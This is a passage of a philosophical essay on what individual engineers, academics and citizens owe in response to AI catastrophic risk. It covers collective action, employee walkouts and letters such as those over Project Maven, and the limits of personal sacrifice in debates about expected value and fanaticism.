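To consider how many people should hold back, Kahn imagines 90 people who each release a chemical into a lake. Twenty release chemical A, 30 release B and 40 release C, and if all three are present they form a gas that kills six people. As Kahn reads Derek Parfit, only the 20 who release A must stop, because they are the smallest group that could prevent the deaths. Kahn would ask all 90 to stop. She objects that Parfit's plan would fail if even one of the 20 ignored the rule, and that it seems unfair to put the whole burden on 20 people who did the same as everyone else.

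Suppose each person has a 95% chance of obeying, independently of the others. Under Parfit's rule, the chance that all 20 obey is 36%. Under Kahn's rule, the six people survive if everyone in at least one group obeys, which has a 56% chance. That is still poor, which is why Kahn wants a government to step in. If a law with inspections raised obedience to 99.9%, banning chemical A alone would work 98% of the time. The other 70 people could carry on as before, and the government could make them share the costs of the ban.

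Kahn's argument applies to only part of the AI problem. She sets aside harm done by an organised body such as a company, because we can hold the company responsible for it. Her argument therefore doesn't cover the decision to release a particular model, but it fits the race between companies quite well, since each company responds to the others and nobody planned the result. On Kahn's view, until there are rules to slow the race, the engineer should mostly avoid work that speeds it up, unless there is a strong reason to do it.

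### When others refuse

Suppose the engineer asks six colleagues to help her draft a request for longer safety tests. Two think longer tests would let a careless rival win. Three agree with her but fear their manager, and one agrees but says he is too busy.

On Collins's account, she has done what the duty required for now. She doesn't have to do the group's work alone, just as nobody at the bus stop has to try to move a tree that is too heavy for one person. She should still do whatever is useful without the others, such as sending her manager the test results, as someone at the bus stop should still call an ambulance. She should also stay ready to try again, because the three frightened colleagues may feel differently after the next accident.

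The two who disagree with her aren't shirking, and she should listen to them because they may be right. The frightened ones need a safer way to join. The busy one is leaving the work to others, and whether she must do more because he does less depends on how much one person can be morally required to do. Since some people will refuse, an organiser who needs 40 helpers should ask many more than 40.

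### Young's four measures

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young also thought that people must organise, but she was more interested in what each of them should do. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes a single mother in an American city who has to leave her flat, can't find another she can afford near her work, and can't pay a deposit. The landlords, employers, buyers and planning officials involved have mostly followed the accepted rules, but together they have left many people at risk of homelessness.

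Under Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process like this shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, and they can do so only by acting with others. The model adds to ordinary blame rather than replacing it, so a landlord who breaks the law is still at fault. To decide what to do, people should consider four things:

- *Power.* How much can she influence the process?
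- *Privilege.* How much does she benefit from it, and how easily could she afford to change?
- *Interest.* How much does she stand to gain from changing it?
- *Collective ability.* Does she already belong to a group that could act?

Our three people might answer like this:

| | Power | Privilege | Interest | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Some influence over one model | High pay, and shares that grow with the company | Wants to be safe, but would lose money if AI slowed | Hundreds of colleagues whom the company needs |
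| Academic | Officials may ask for his advice | A secure post, and perhaps grants for AI research | Wants to be safe, and wants access to the companies' tests | A university, a professional society and co-authors abroad |
| Citizen | One vote and some letters | A useful chatbot | Her safety, and perhaps her job | A union, a local party or a congregation, if she belongs to one |

The engineer scores highest on power and privilege, but collective ability may matter most for her because she can talk to hundreds of colleagues over lunch. If she spends her evenings writing alone to senators, she is probably neglecting her best opportunity, which is to organise with those colleagues. The academic's equivalent is a joint statement from researchers in several countries about what they need to see to check a company's claims.

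Interest is the most controversial of Young's criteria, because it gives victims responsibilities too. She thought reformers who don't listen to victims often propose changes that don't help them. An illustrator who has lost most of her clients to AI probably knows better than any engineer what would help illustrators. If the danger is extinction, though, nearly everyone has the same interest in preventing it, so this criterion does little to distinguish one person's responsibility from another's.

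Young also held that we may criticise people who neglect this shared responsibility but shouldn't blame them. In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objects that this lets them off too easily. If the citizen ought to join a campaign this year and doesn't bother, next year she has failed to do something she ought to have done. Nussbaum seems right, provided we blame the citizen only for not trying, because she couldn't have guaranteed that the campaign would succeed.

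### A walkout that needs 40 people

Suppose 100 engineers want their company to delay a dangerous model. If at least 40 of them walk out, the company will have to agree. If fewer do, it will fire them and release the model on time. Each engineer would gladly walk out with 39 others, but none wants to lose her job without delaying the model.

What each engineer should do depends on what she expects the others to do. If she thinks that each of the other 99 has a 35% chance of joining, independently of the others, the chance that at least 39 will join her is about 21%. If she puts each colleague's chance at 45%, it is about 89%. A small change in confidence therefore makes a large difference, and a small drop can lead all 100 to stay at their desks even though they all wanted to go.

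Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each person is willing to act if she can be sure that the others will too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) instead describes the race between companies as a prisoner's dilemma, which strictly means that each company would do better by racing even if it knew that all the others would slow down. It isn't clear which game the companies are in. Inspectors who can confirm that everyone has slowed down might be enough to keep companies from racing in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma would also require penalties.

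The engineers can solve their problem with a conditional pledge. Each signs a promise to walk out next Monday if at least 40 people have signed by Friday. An outside lawyer keeps the names secret and destroys the list if fewer than 40 people sign. Nobody who signs risks walking out with only five colleagues, so anyone willing to walk out with 39 others can safely sign.

Some signers may still stay at their desks on Monday. If each has a 90% chance of turning up, and exactly 40 have signed, the chance that all 40 come is 1.5%. If the pledge takes effect at 50 signatures instead, the chance that at least 40 come is about 99%, but 50 signatures are harder to collect.

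The pledge also doesn't stop people from leaving the risk to others. An engineer who expects 60 colleagues to sign may decide that they don't need her. The list of signers could leak. The company might offer independent testing on Saturday, so the pledge should specify who decides whether that is enough.

Forty might also be the wrong number, especially if AI systems can do some of the missing work. Zvi expects AI employees to lose their leverage over time and urges them to organise while they still have it.

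In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, so they were risking much less than most people who threaten to quit.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Employees who objected wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the project and to promise publicly that Google would never build warfare technology. More than 3,100 people had signed by early April 2018, when the *New York Times* published the letter. By mid-May about 4,000 had signed, nearly 5% of the staff of Google's parent company, and around a dozen employees had resigned.

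The employees got most of what they had asked for. Google at first defended the work as non-offensive, but on 1 June it told staff it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, though it would keep working with the military in other ways.

It probably helped that the first contract was small, worth $9 million according to the head of Google's cloud business, though internal emails showed the company hoped for much more. The employees were also hard to replace, and the press was following the story.

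They didn't stop Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors, including Palantir, whose Maven contract was worth up to about $1.3 billion by May 2025. Google dropped its promised ban on AI for weapons in February 2025. In 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter against loosening the limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, but Google signed the deal that Alex Turner had tried to prevent. By then protesting had become riskier for Google's staff, because the company had dismissed about 50 people in 2024, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins over a contract with Israel.

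So the protest kept Google out of some military work for several years. That mattered a lot to employees who didn't want their own work used in war, but it did much less for anyone who wanted the Pentagon to stop. Kahn says the duty to organise continues after people have won the rules they wanted, because somebody has to check that the authorities enforce them. People need to check at least as carefully that a company keeps a promise to its own staff.

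### "Pacing the Frontier"

The signatories of the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI if that became necessary. They made no demand of their employers. They wrote that AI companies might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

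The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. Zvi counted 1,224 a day later, and Willison gives a later figure of 1,324. Since most of the names were there from the start, the organisers must have collected them before publishing, so few people had to be the first to sign publicly. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved an early copy of the list, which shows 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Jacob Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned.

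The signatories didn't all want the same thing. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately slowing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticised the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, signed this one and hoped any new controls wouldn't become excessive. Nate Soares called the letter progress but thought it far too mild. He pointed out that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, somebody would close it at once.

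Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) also lists the chief scientist of Meta's AI division as a signatory.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. But the first reason Amodei gives is how fast AI had advanced since the summer, so the letter may have had little to do with his call.

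On 29 September six companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page agreement to "police yourselves", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. In early December, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These are real changes if the companies carry them out, but they aren't what the signatories asked for. Auditors hired by six American companies can't slow the race, and they have no authority over a laboratory in China.

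### Pressure or cover?

When an employer endorses its employees' letter, the employees may have persuaded it, or they may be making it look responsible without asking it to change anything.

A good deal of evidence suggests that the letter gave the companies cover. Axios reports that on 4 June, nearly eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a global pause, so its staff were asking for something their employer already wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the letter's wording. According to The AI Daily Brief, some critics complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself.

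The signatures suggest the same thing. Zvi quotes Andrew Trask's count, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. People may find it easier to sign when the boss has signed too, but the difference could equally be because Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI. Signing can't have felt entirely safe, because nearly a quarter of the people on akrolsmir's copy were anonymous.

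A reader of Zvi's newsletter argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, and doubted that this one would change government policy. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that officials often don't know which warnings to take seriously, and that a letter signed by a thousand informed people lets them do things they otherwise wouldn't dare to.

An endorsement can also be used as pressure later. If OpenAI lobbied against tools for slowing AI, any of the 330 employees on the list could publicly ask why. The signatories also know who shares their concern, which will help if they want to organise a walkout.

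We could use Young's measure of power to judge the people who signed. For an engineer who can't delay anything, a signature may be a reasonable share of the work. A chief executive can delay a release, pay for more testing or offer to slow down if two named rivals do the same, so a signature is a very small part of what he could do. Amodei has done more than sign. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would let the government block dangerous training, and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic would benefit from a slowdown that kept the companies in their present order.

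Employees who want to be sure they are applying pressure could ask for something that would cost their employer money. For example, they could say they won't work on the release of a particular model until outsiders have seen the results of a specified test.

### Does this let companies and governments off?

Some people think it is a mistake to pay so much attention to individual duty, and they often cite the personal carbon footprint as an example. In the mid-2000s the oil company BP promoted a calculator that let people work out their own emissions, and critics say this drew attention away from the companies selling the fuel.

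Easy personal steps can weaken support for stronger policies. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann and colleagues found that people were less likely to back a carbon tax if they could also choose to enrol households in green energy by default. Participants seem to have hoped that this easy step would make the painful tax unnecessary. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the enrolment would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

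Something similar could happen with AI. A citizen who cancels her chatbot subscription may feel that she has done her part. Newspapers may discuss whether engineers are good people instead of what the law should require of their employers. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed assigned far more responsibility to companies and governments than to the public, and anyone who reads only about engineers' consciences could easily forget that.

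The usual reply to this objection is that governments seldom act until people press them to, and that political action depends on individuals who write bills, hold meetings and knock on doors. The objection is therefore strong against telling people to avoid contributing to the harm themselves, but much weaker against telling them to organise.

The objection still has some force, because a company could use the duty to organise as an excuse too. If it released a model without testing it properly, it might say that nobody had campaigned for a testing law. But the company had a duty to be careful whether or not anyone campaigned.

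Organising can also make a small effort much more effective. Take the representative who asks for a briefing on AI in any week when she gets at least ten letters about it. If she usually gets two, the citizen's letter alone will almost certainly not bring the total to ten, but the citizen and nine friends could guarantee the briefing by all writing in the same week.

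## How much must one person give up?

In one week, the citizen and her nine friends each spend about an hour writing a letter. If the representative gets her briefing, one of the friends will probably suggest writing to another representative, and after that there will be a petition, a hearing and an election. The danger will still be there after all of these, and sooner or later the citizen will wonder whether she has done enough.

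### Eight billion lives

On the simple view described earlier, a person weighs what they would give up by acting against the loss they could expect to prevent, and there is no limit on how much they may have to give up. If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of preventing it outweighs everything one person could give up.

About eight billion people are alive today. Suppose an hour of the citizen's work lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all by one in a billion. On average, she saves eight lives:

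8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save one person from malaria. Her hour would therefore do as much good as a $40,000 donation, and so would the next hour, so it's hard to see when she could ever justify taking time off.

If her hour lowers the chance by only one in a trillion, though, she saves 0.008 lives. She also can't be sure that she is helping. Her campaign might slow down a careful company and let a careless one win. Suppose she is 55% likely to lower the risk by one in a billion and 45% likely to raise it by the same amount:

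(55% × 8) − (45% × 8) = 0.8

| What an hour's work does | Lives saved on average | Cost of saving as many with bed nets |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the chance by one in a billion | 8 | $40,000 |
| 55% likely to do that, 45% likely to do the reverse | 0.8 | $4,000 |
| Lowers the chance by one in a trillion | 0.008 | $40 |

If she were only 49% likely to help, she would do better to watch the film.

Nobody knows which of these figures is right. The citizen could try to estimate the figure for a single letter. Say there is one chance in ten that her letter triggers the briefing, one in 1,000 that the briefing changes the representative's vote, one in 500 that this vote decides the bill, and one in 1,000 that the bill prevents a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives one chance in five billion, or an expected 1.6 lives saved. But the last three figures are guesses, and each could easily be ten times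 too high or too low, so the answer could be anywhere from 0.0016 to 1,600 lives.

The difference between 55% and 45% is just as hard to establish. You would have to toss a coin about 800 times to tell with reasonable confidence whether it is fair or lands heads 55% of the time. We can't test an AI law's effect this way, because we can't repeat the next 20 years hundreds of times with and without the law.

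### A mugger without a gun

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun, so he offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a magical reward tomorrow in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has magic powers and will keep his word. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal always maximises expected value, and he hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days and the loss is only one. If Pascal had thought the chance was smaller, the mugger could have promised more.

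The case for worrying about AI is much stronger than the mugger's. Many experts put the chance of a catastrophe at several percent, and people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. The chance that one citizen's letter prevents a catastrophe is tiny, but the stakes are limited if we count only living people. There are only eight billion of them, so nobody can keep raising the stakes as the mugger did.

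The stakes can grow again once we count future generations. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) moves the scene to a quiet pub, where the mugger wants a pint of beer. Instead of claiming magic powers, he appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long future and to the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect it. In a similar example from *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney, 2026), you might be a symptomless carrier of a new disease that could wipe out humanity. If you maximised expected value, you might have to avoid restaurants and concerts for good, and wear full protective equipment to work.

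### Can we ignore tiny chances?

*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) proposes treating very small chances as zero, whatever the stakes. One of Monton's reasons is that we only live once. Someone who could take a vast number of long shots would benefit on average, but nobody lives long enough to take that many.

A lot depends on where the cut-off is. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. That cut-off would let the citizen ignore her letter and nearly every vote she will ever cast. A cut-off of one in a quadrillion would still let Pascal keep his wallet, but the citizen would have to count her letter in full.

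A cut-off high enough to excuse the citizen also lets many people ignore small effects that add up to a large one. Suppose ten million people could each lower the chance of a catastrophe by one in five billion, and their efforts add up. If they all treat their own effect as zero, they pass up a reduction of 0.2 percentage points, which is worth 16 million lives in expectation.

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) makes a related reply to Monton. How well the world goes depends on many people's choices, so taking long shots can be a good policy for everyone even if it rarely succeeds for any one person. This argument applies better to malaria than to extinction, which happens at most once and so can't average out. Still, no sensible government would ignore a 0.2-point difference in the chance that everyone dies.

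Wilkinson also objects to ignoring tiny chances. Most people would swap the certainty of saving one life for a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion. They would probably also swap that for a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more. After enough of these swaps, they would have a tiny chance of saving an unimaginable number. Anyone who won't go that far has to refuse one particular swap, even though it looks just like the one before.

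A stranger objection to preferring a small sure benefit over a long shot involves the Indus Valley. Someone with this preference doesn't know how much happiness and misery there was in the valley 4,000 years ago, and neither choice can change it. Wilkinson shows that if she is uncertain enough about it, in the right way, the long shot gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given total of good across all of history, so she should prefer the long shot. But if archaeologists told her the true figure, whatever it was, she would go back to the sure benefit. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than accepting that a tiny chance of a big enough prize can outweigh a sure benefit.

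Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* rejects that conclusion and defends a theory on which we shouldn't give up sure things of moderate value for tiny chances of enormous value. Tarsney takes a position in between. He argues that rational people can have a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but can't hold the most comprehensive version of either view.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* offers a more modest reason for ignoring some tiny chances: our evidence is rarely detailed enough for us to know what they are. This seems the most useful point for the citizen. When an estimate runs from 0.0016 lives to 1,600, and may have the wrong sign, she can't use it to show either that she must give up her evenings or that her letter is worthless. But she does know that representatives read letters and vote on bills, which gives her a good reason to write.

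### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom estimates that if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be ten million billion future lives. By that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save ten million lives on average, compared with eight if we count only people alive today. Thorstad argues that calculations like this contain three mistakes.

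One mistake is to treat an effort made today as if it protected humanity for a billion years. People now may be able to lower the risk in this century, but their descendants will face new risks in each of the ten million centuries after it. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to fall to about two in a million per century. Some researchers put the risk for this century at 15% to 20%.

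Another mistake is to ignore other dangers. If AI doesn't kill everyone, a pandemic still might. If each century has ten billion lives and a 20% risk of extinction, the expected number of future lives is only about 40 billion. The more dangerous someone thinks later centuries will be, the less she should expect to achieve by helping humanity survive this one.

The third mistake is to assume that the Earth's population will stay large. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, and Thorstad cites a projection in which only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. If the number is 30 billion, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves, on average, 30 future people and eight living ones.

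These corrections greatly reduce the largest estimates, but they don't affect the calculation for people alive today, which was already large enough that it could require the citizen to give up their evenings. And someone who gives even one chance in 1,000 to Bostrom's ten million billion should still expect ten thousand billion future lives. A one-in-a-billion reduction in risk would then save 10,000 of them on average, so the calculation still depends on a small chance of saving an enormous number of lives.

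### Singer's pond

The arguments about tiny chances are mostly about which choice is better. How much a person must sacrifice is a separate question, because people aren't always obliged to do what is best. Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* defends a version of Wilkinson's conclusion limited to rescues, but suggests that people may often be justified in their reluctance to accept such conclusions.

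In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Anyone should wade in, even though it will ruin their clothes. Singer's explanation is that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. It doesn't matter how far away the victim is or how many other people could help.

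If an hour of campaigning saves eight lives, hardly anything else the citizen could do with the hour is of comparable importance. Under Singer's principle, she would have to keep campaigning until more work made her ill or less effective. Even if that figure is too high, the principle still applies. If the hour saves only 0.0016 lives, it does as much good as $8 worth of bed nets, and she would have to work overtime instead and donate the pay. What she learns about AI may change which cause she should help, but it doesn't change how much she must give.

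Singer also stated a weaker principle, under which we must help only if doing so sacrifices nothing morally significant. Later, in *The Life You Can Save* (2009), he suggested that financially comfortable people publicly commit to giving about 5% of their income, and the very rich more, because more people will meet a standard that seems achievable.

Other philosophers think even the true standard is lower than Singer's principle implies. Samuel Scheffler argued in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that each person may give her own interests extra weight. If the citizen may give her own losses 100 times the weight of other people's, she can refuse to give up a holiday for a slightly larger benefit to strangers. But large enough stakes can outweigh her losses at any fixed weight, and here the stakes can be eight billion lives or more.

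A limit on the total a person must give would protect her better. In *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), Garrett Cullity argues that what a person has already given should count when we decide whether she must give more. He also argues that we help people partly so that they can have friendships and projects of their own, which would make little sense if having them were wrong.

### When others don't do their share

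Liam Murphy's rule that nobody has to do more than they would if everyone did their part would also limit what the citizen owes. *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) bases the rule on fairness, treating helping others as a project that everyone shares. Suppose good AI laws would take ten million hours of volunteer work a year, and a million people understand the problem well enough to help, so each owes ten hours. If only 50,000 of them helped, finishing the work would take 200 hours each, but under Murphy's rule each would still owe only ten.

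Anja Karnein replies in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014) that people do have a duty to take up the slack. The 50,000 have a fair complaint against those who stayed at home, but the people in danger did nothing to deserve less help. That seems right, and it's why the bystander in the earlier example must pull out both drowning children.

But the bystander can save the second child by herself, whereas if one volunteer works an extra 190 hours, millions of hours are still missing. So the duty to take up the slack is strongest when one person can do everything someone else has left undone. The engineer's colleague, for example, agreed that the company should test its models for longer but said he was too busy to help write the request. If his part would have taken two hours, the engineer should probably do it herself, because otherwise the request won't go out. But she can't do the work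 of the thousand people it might take to slow the race, and it would be unfair to expect her to try.

People who do other people's share of the work may also teach them to rely on it. If the engineer writes every memo for three years, her colleagues will have no reason to learn how. After a while, she may do more good by finding a colleague to share the writing.

### Duties that leave room to choose

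Immanuel Kant distinguished perfect duties, such as keeping a promise, from imperfect duties, such as helping others. The duty to help requires a person to make other people's welfare one of her aims, but she has some choice about whom she helps, when and how much. But if she turns down every campaign for ten years, she doesn't really have that aim.

This suits the citizen well. She can work on AI laws in spring and look after her uncle in summer, or decide that malaria is the better cause and leave AI to others.

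In an emergency, people have much less freedom to choose when and how they help. A doctor can choose which evenings she volunteers at a clinic, but she must help a man who collapses in front of her. If AI might kill everyone within a few years, one could argue that all of us are now in that kind of emergency.

The comparison with the doctor doesn't quite work. The doctor must help because a particular person needs her now, she can probably save him, and nobody better placed is there. A threat to the whole world can be an emergency without putting any one citizen in that position on a given day. The threat may also last ten years. Even in a pandemic, hospitals send nurses home to sleep, partly because exhausted nurses make mistakes and partly because nurses have lives outside work.

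The size of the danger gives people a reason to do more overall, but they can choose when to act unless a particular opportunity is about to close. If a regulator accepts comments on a testing rule until Friday, and the academic is one of three people who know that the test doesn't work, he shouldn't wait until summer to comment. If the engineer is the only person who has seen a model fail, and the release is on Monday, she has about as little choice of when to act as the doctor does.

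### What the sacrifices would be

Insiders differ in how much they would lose by resigning or speaking out. Suppose our engineer earns $500,000 a year and could earn $150,000 at an organisation that tests AI models. She would lose $350,000 a year and still be paid more than most people. Shares she hasn't yet earned, like those Jacob Coxon gave up, are easier to lose than savings because she doesn't live on them. She might answer that if she stayed and donated the $350,000 for bed nets, it could save 70 people a year, ignoring tax. This is a serious argument if she does donate the money.

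Losing a career is worse than losing a year's pay, especially for someone young. An engineer with ten years' experience and a good reputation can probably find other work, but a doctoral student who criticises the only three companies in her field may never get to use what she has spent six years learning.

Resigning can force an immigrant to leave the country where she has made her home. In the United States, someone on an H-1B visa, a common work visa for engineers, usually has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another employer to sponsor her, change her immigration status or leave. If her children go to school there, she would give up far more by resigning than a colleague who is a US citizen. Others can reasonably ask her to report a fault in confidence, but not to lead a walkout.

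The engineer also has moral duties to her family. If her sick child's treatment depends on the company's health insurance, she has to weigh one duty against another, and most of us would think badly of her if she resigned without arranging other cover. Her partner should also have a say, because he would share the sacrifice. But having a family is a much weaker reason to stay until the children have finished university than to stay until she has found another job.

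People tend to notice the damage to their health last. Someone who reads about extinction every night may lose sleep and start snapping at her children, without making anyone safer. She can take a month off. Her health matters for its own sake, not just because rest would make her a better campaigner.

Some of these losses can be shared or prevented. Colleagues can pay into a fund for anyone dismissed for raising a safety problem, and a university can promise not to punish a student for criticising a donor. If 200 engineers put in $2,000 each, the fund could pay one of them $100,000 a year for four years. Murphy's fair share is then easier to meet, because no one person has to lose everything.

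### Do the highly paid owe more?

People who earn more should generally give up more. A highly paid engineer can give up 20% of her income and hardly change how she lives, while a cafeteria worker who gave up 20% might be unable to pay the rent. If the engineer's high pay comes from building systems she thinks are dangerous, she has also gained from a risk that other people bear. A dentist with the same income and knowledge of AI can afford to give as much, but he hasn't gained from that risk.

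High pay doesn't bring influence, however. The engineer may have a duty to give more money and time than the academic, but a minister may still listen to the academic and not to her. A well-paid engineer can't always spare the money either, for example if she is supporting her parents and two brothers abroad.

Highly paid people also have some control over how much they can afford to lose. If an engineer has worried about her company for three years but still bought a house she can afford only on her salary there, she will find it very hard to leave. Her loss would be real, but because she helped cause it, it excuses her less than a debt she took on before she understood the danger. If she had lived on half her pay for those three years, she would now have roughly three years' living costs saved.

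### Refusing to take part

Nearly all of these limits apply to duties to help. Most people think that we must accept much greater losses to avoid harming a stranger than to help one. A man doesn't have to spend his life savings on a stranger's operation, but he must not poison the stranger to protect his savings. Murphy's limit, too, is a limit on the duty to benefit others, so an engineer who has refused her fair share of harmful tasks this year can't use it to justify accepting the next one.

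A person can refuse to do any number of harmful things at once but cannot help every good cause, which is another reason why duties not to harm usually leave less room to choose than duties to help. Singer and other consequentialists deny that the difference between harming and failing to help matters in itself, and think letting people die is often just as wrong as killing them.

If the common view is right, the engineer might have to give up far more to stop contributing than the citizen has to give up to help. How much more depends on whether her work wrongs the people it endangers, and on how large her part in it is. A woman who helps to plan a poisoning must stop, no matter what she has to give up. One who maintains the payroll software at a company that takes reckless risks has a much weaker duty to leave, and losing her visa might outweigh it. Refusing can also do harm if the engineer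 is the person who tests whether the safeguards work.

The engineer may also be able to refuse without resigning, by turning down one project, asking for a transfer, or declining to put her name to a claim she thinks is false. An engineer with a sick child and a work visa may have a good excuse for staying in a job she has doubts about, but she has a much weaker one for writing "no concerns" on a review form when she has some.
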